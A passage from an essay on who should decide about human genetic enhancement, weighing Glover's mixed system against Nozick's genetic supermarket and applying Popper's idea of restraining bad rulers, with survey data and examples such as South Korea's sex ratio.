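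If the supermarket sold a harmful product, the harm would also be easier to contain. Suppose any genetic plan has a one-in-ten chance of turning out badly. If a government applies one plan to every child, there is a one-in-ten chance that it harms them all. If thousands of families choose different plans that succeed or fail independently, about a tenth of the children will be harmed. The expected number of harmed children is the same, but in the second case the rest are unharmed, and later parents can see what went wrong.

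Fashion weakens this advantage because, as Glover pointed out, parents might converge on a few types without anyone ordering them to. They might all choose intelligence or athletic skill and leave out a sense of humour. He especially feared that parents who had never noticed how much they valued emotional warmth might accidentally reduce it and create people with "a deep coldness".

Glover also thought that society should protect children from some of their parents' choices. He imagined a religious sect whose members want their children to have a religious symbol on their faces and to be unable to read, so that books cannot weaken their faith. People who support compulsory schooling and laws against cruelty would presumably want to forbid this. Nozick's own reference to moral limits implies that somebody has to set them.

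Even reasonable choices can add up to a result that most parents dislike. Glover's example is a society in which parents think that selfish and competitive children will get ahead. Suppose that making a child more competitive lowers her happiness by 1 unit but gives her an advantage worth 3 units over children whose parents don't do this. Parents who make the change when nobody else does leave their child 2 units better off. If everybody else has made it, refusing leaves their child 3 units behind, which is worse than the 1 unit she would lose if they joined in. Once all parents have joined in, no child has an advantage and every child is 1 unit worse off.

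Parents have already produced one collective effect of this kind. In 1990 South Korea had about 116 newborn boys for every 100 girls, rather than the natural 105 or so, because many parents wanted sons and aborted female fetuses. The ratio returned to normal by the late 2000s. A ban on revealing a fetus's sex and a growing preference for daughters may have helped. Nozick thought parents might correct a shortage once they knew which sex would be in demand, or that charities could pay them to do so. Glover doubted that either would work. In South Korea the correction came too late for men born around 1990, who had fewer women their own age to marry.

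Inequality is harder to prevent. Dianne Nicol, who led the Australian jury project, told the Department of Health that gene editing would probably be very expensive and that only the rich might be able to use it. Rich families already buy better schooling, but edited genes would pass to their grandchildren without further payment. The British jurors proposed public funding. This would remove the price barrier, but a government would have to decide which changes to fund, so officials would regain some of the influence over future people that the supermarket was supposed to take from them.

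Glover preferred a mixed system in which parents take the initiative and the public sets limits on what they can choose. He accepted that a central decision might be justified if it were the only way to gain a huge benefit or avoid a catastrophe. He expected much political argument over the limits, and wrote that elections in the twenty-first century might be about issues deeper than economics.

The mixed system seems better than either a custodian or an unrestricted market. An official who can only forbid things has less room to impose his own ideal than one who can order them. But a government that banned every choice except obedient children would in effect be a custodian, so the public also needs some control over which choices are banned.

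### Who the public thinks should decide

Engelsberg Ideas' *What does the future of evolution look like?* describes a 1997 telephone survey for *Harper's Magazine* in which few Americans wanted any human to have the power to control a child's genetic characteristics before birth. Asked to choose who should have that power, 70% said God, 16% "no one", 11% parents and less than 1% doctors.

The survey is old, and it did not offer governments, scientists or voters as answers. "The power to control" also sounds more sinister than treating a disease. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth, but 19% thought it appropriate to do so to make a baby more intelligent. So people who would refuse anyone general control over heredity may still accept particular treatments. Accepting some uses but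 not others is closer to Glover's mixed system than to Nozick's supermarket.

People also seem to want a say in the rules. Dietram Scheufele and colleagues reported in 2017 broad agreement among Americans that scientists should consult the public before applying gene editing to humans. Religious and non-religious people shared this view, although they differed over whether the editing itself was acceptable.

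### Restraining bad rulers

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that asking who should rule was a mistake. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he blamed Plato for making it the central question of politics. Answering that the best or wisest should rule does not help anyone find them, and it distracts people from what happens when they choose wrongly. Popper instead asked how a country can organise its institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He valued democracy because it lets people remove a government without bloodshed, which they cannot do under a tyranny.

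Popper also suspected that rulers have rarely been above average, either morally or intellectually. The Swedish evidence contradicts him about intelligence, at least in Sweden, but his argument still holds because able and well-meaning rulers also make mistakes. He would not have relied on screening leaders for dark traits either, because a test can fail and a person who passes it can change.

Popper's approach does not entirely avoid Plato's question, because countries still have to choose the people who enforce the limits. Those people may also fail. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman but could not make the dismissal last. Popper accepted that institutions depend on people, and compared institutions to fortresses, which need a good garrison as well as a good design. His approach still has an advantage, because a ruler who wants to escape control must win over judges,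 legislators and auditors, whereas Plato's city depends entirely on its philosophers remaining wise.

Removing a ruler works best when the next one can repair the damage, so decisions that cannot be reversed need restraints that work before they are carried out. A new government can lower a tax, but if North Carolina had dismissed its whole Eugenics Board the day after Elaine Riddick was sterilized, she would still have been unable to have another child.

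One such restraint is to require several separate bodies to agree. If three bodies each wrongly approve a harmful edit 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will approve it only 0.8% of the time. But if each also wrongly rejects a beneficial edit 20% of the time, only about 51% of beneficial edits will get through. This trade is worthwhile if a harmful edit is permanent and people can propose a rejected edit again later. But people can also propose harmful edits again, and a harmful edit proposed ten times has about an 8% chance of getting through, so the bodies should require new evidence before they reconsider an edit.

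Delay can also do permanent harm, because a child born with a fatal disease may die before three committees reach a decision. For now this harm is small, since very few couples need editing to have a healthy child. It would grow if editing became the only way to prevent more diseases.

Glover's answer was a principle of caution, under which people would alter genes only when the risk of disaster was very small and the benefit large enough to justify it. He thought the risks did not support a complete ban, because refusing to change people might be riskier. Starting with a few children would also help, as long as doctors followed them long enough to find delayed harm. A harmful edit in ten children would be terrible for them, but it need not spread through a whole population.

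Some changes would be hard to reverse even if they were technically easy to undo. Glover imagined designers who wanted creative people and discovered too late that they had also made them violent. These people might like the way they were and violently reject any suggestion that their children should be different. The docile subjects Russell feared might accept a correction but would never demand one.

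Popper's argument therefore suggests a limit beyond medical safety. Nobody should be free to give future people traits that make them less able or willing to object, because a country can only remove bad rulers if its people are prepared to complain about them. This would rule out breeding for obedience, as well as creating children who cannot read, as in Glover's example. Parents could still produce people who were cold or vain. The limit would not rule out resistance to disease, since a woman made immune to HIV can still campaign to remove from office the people who made her that way.
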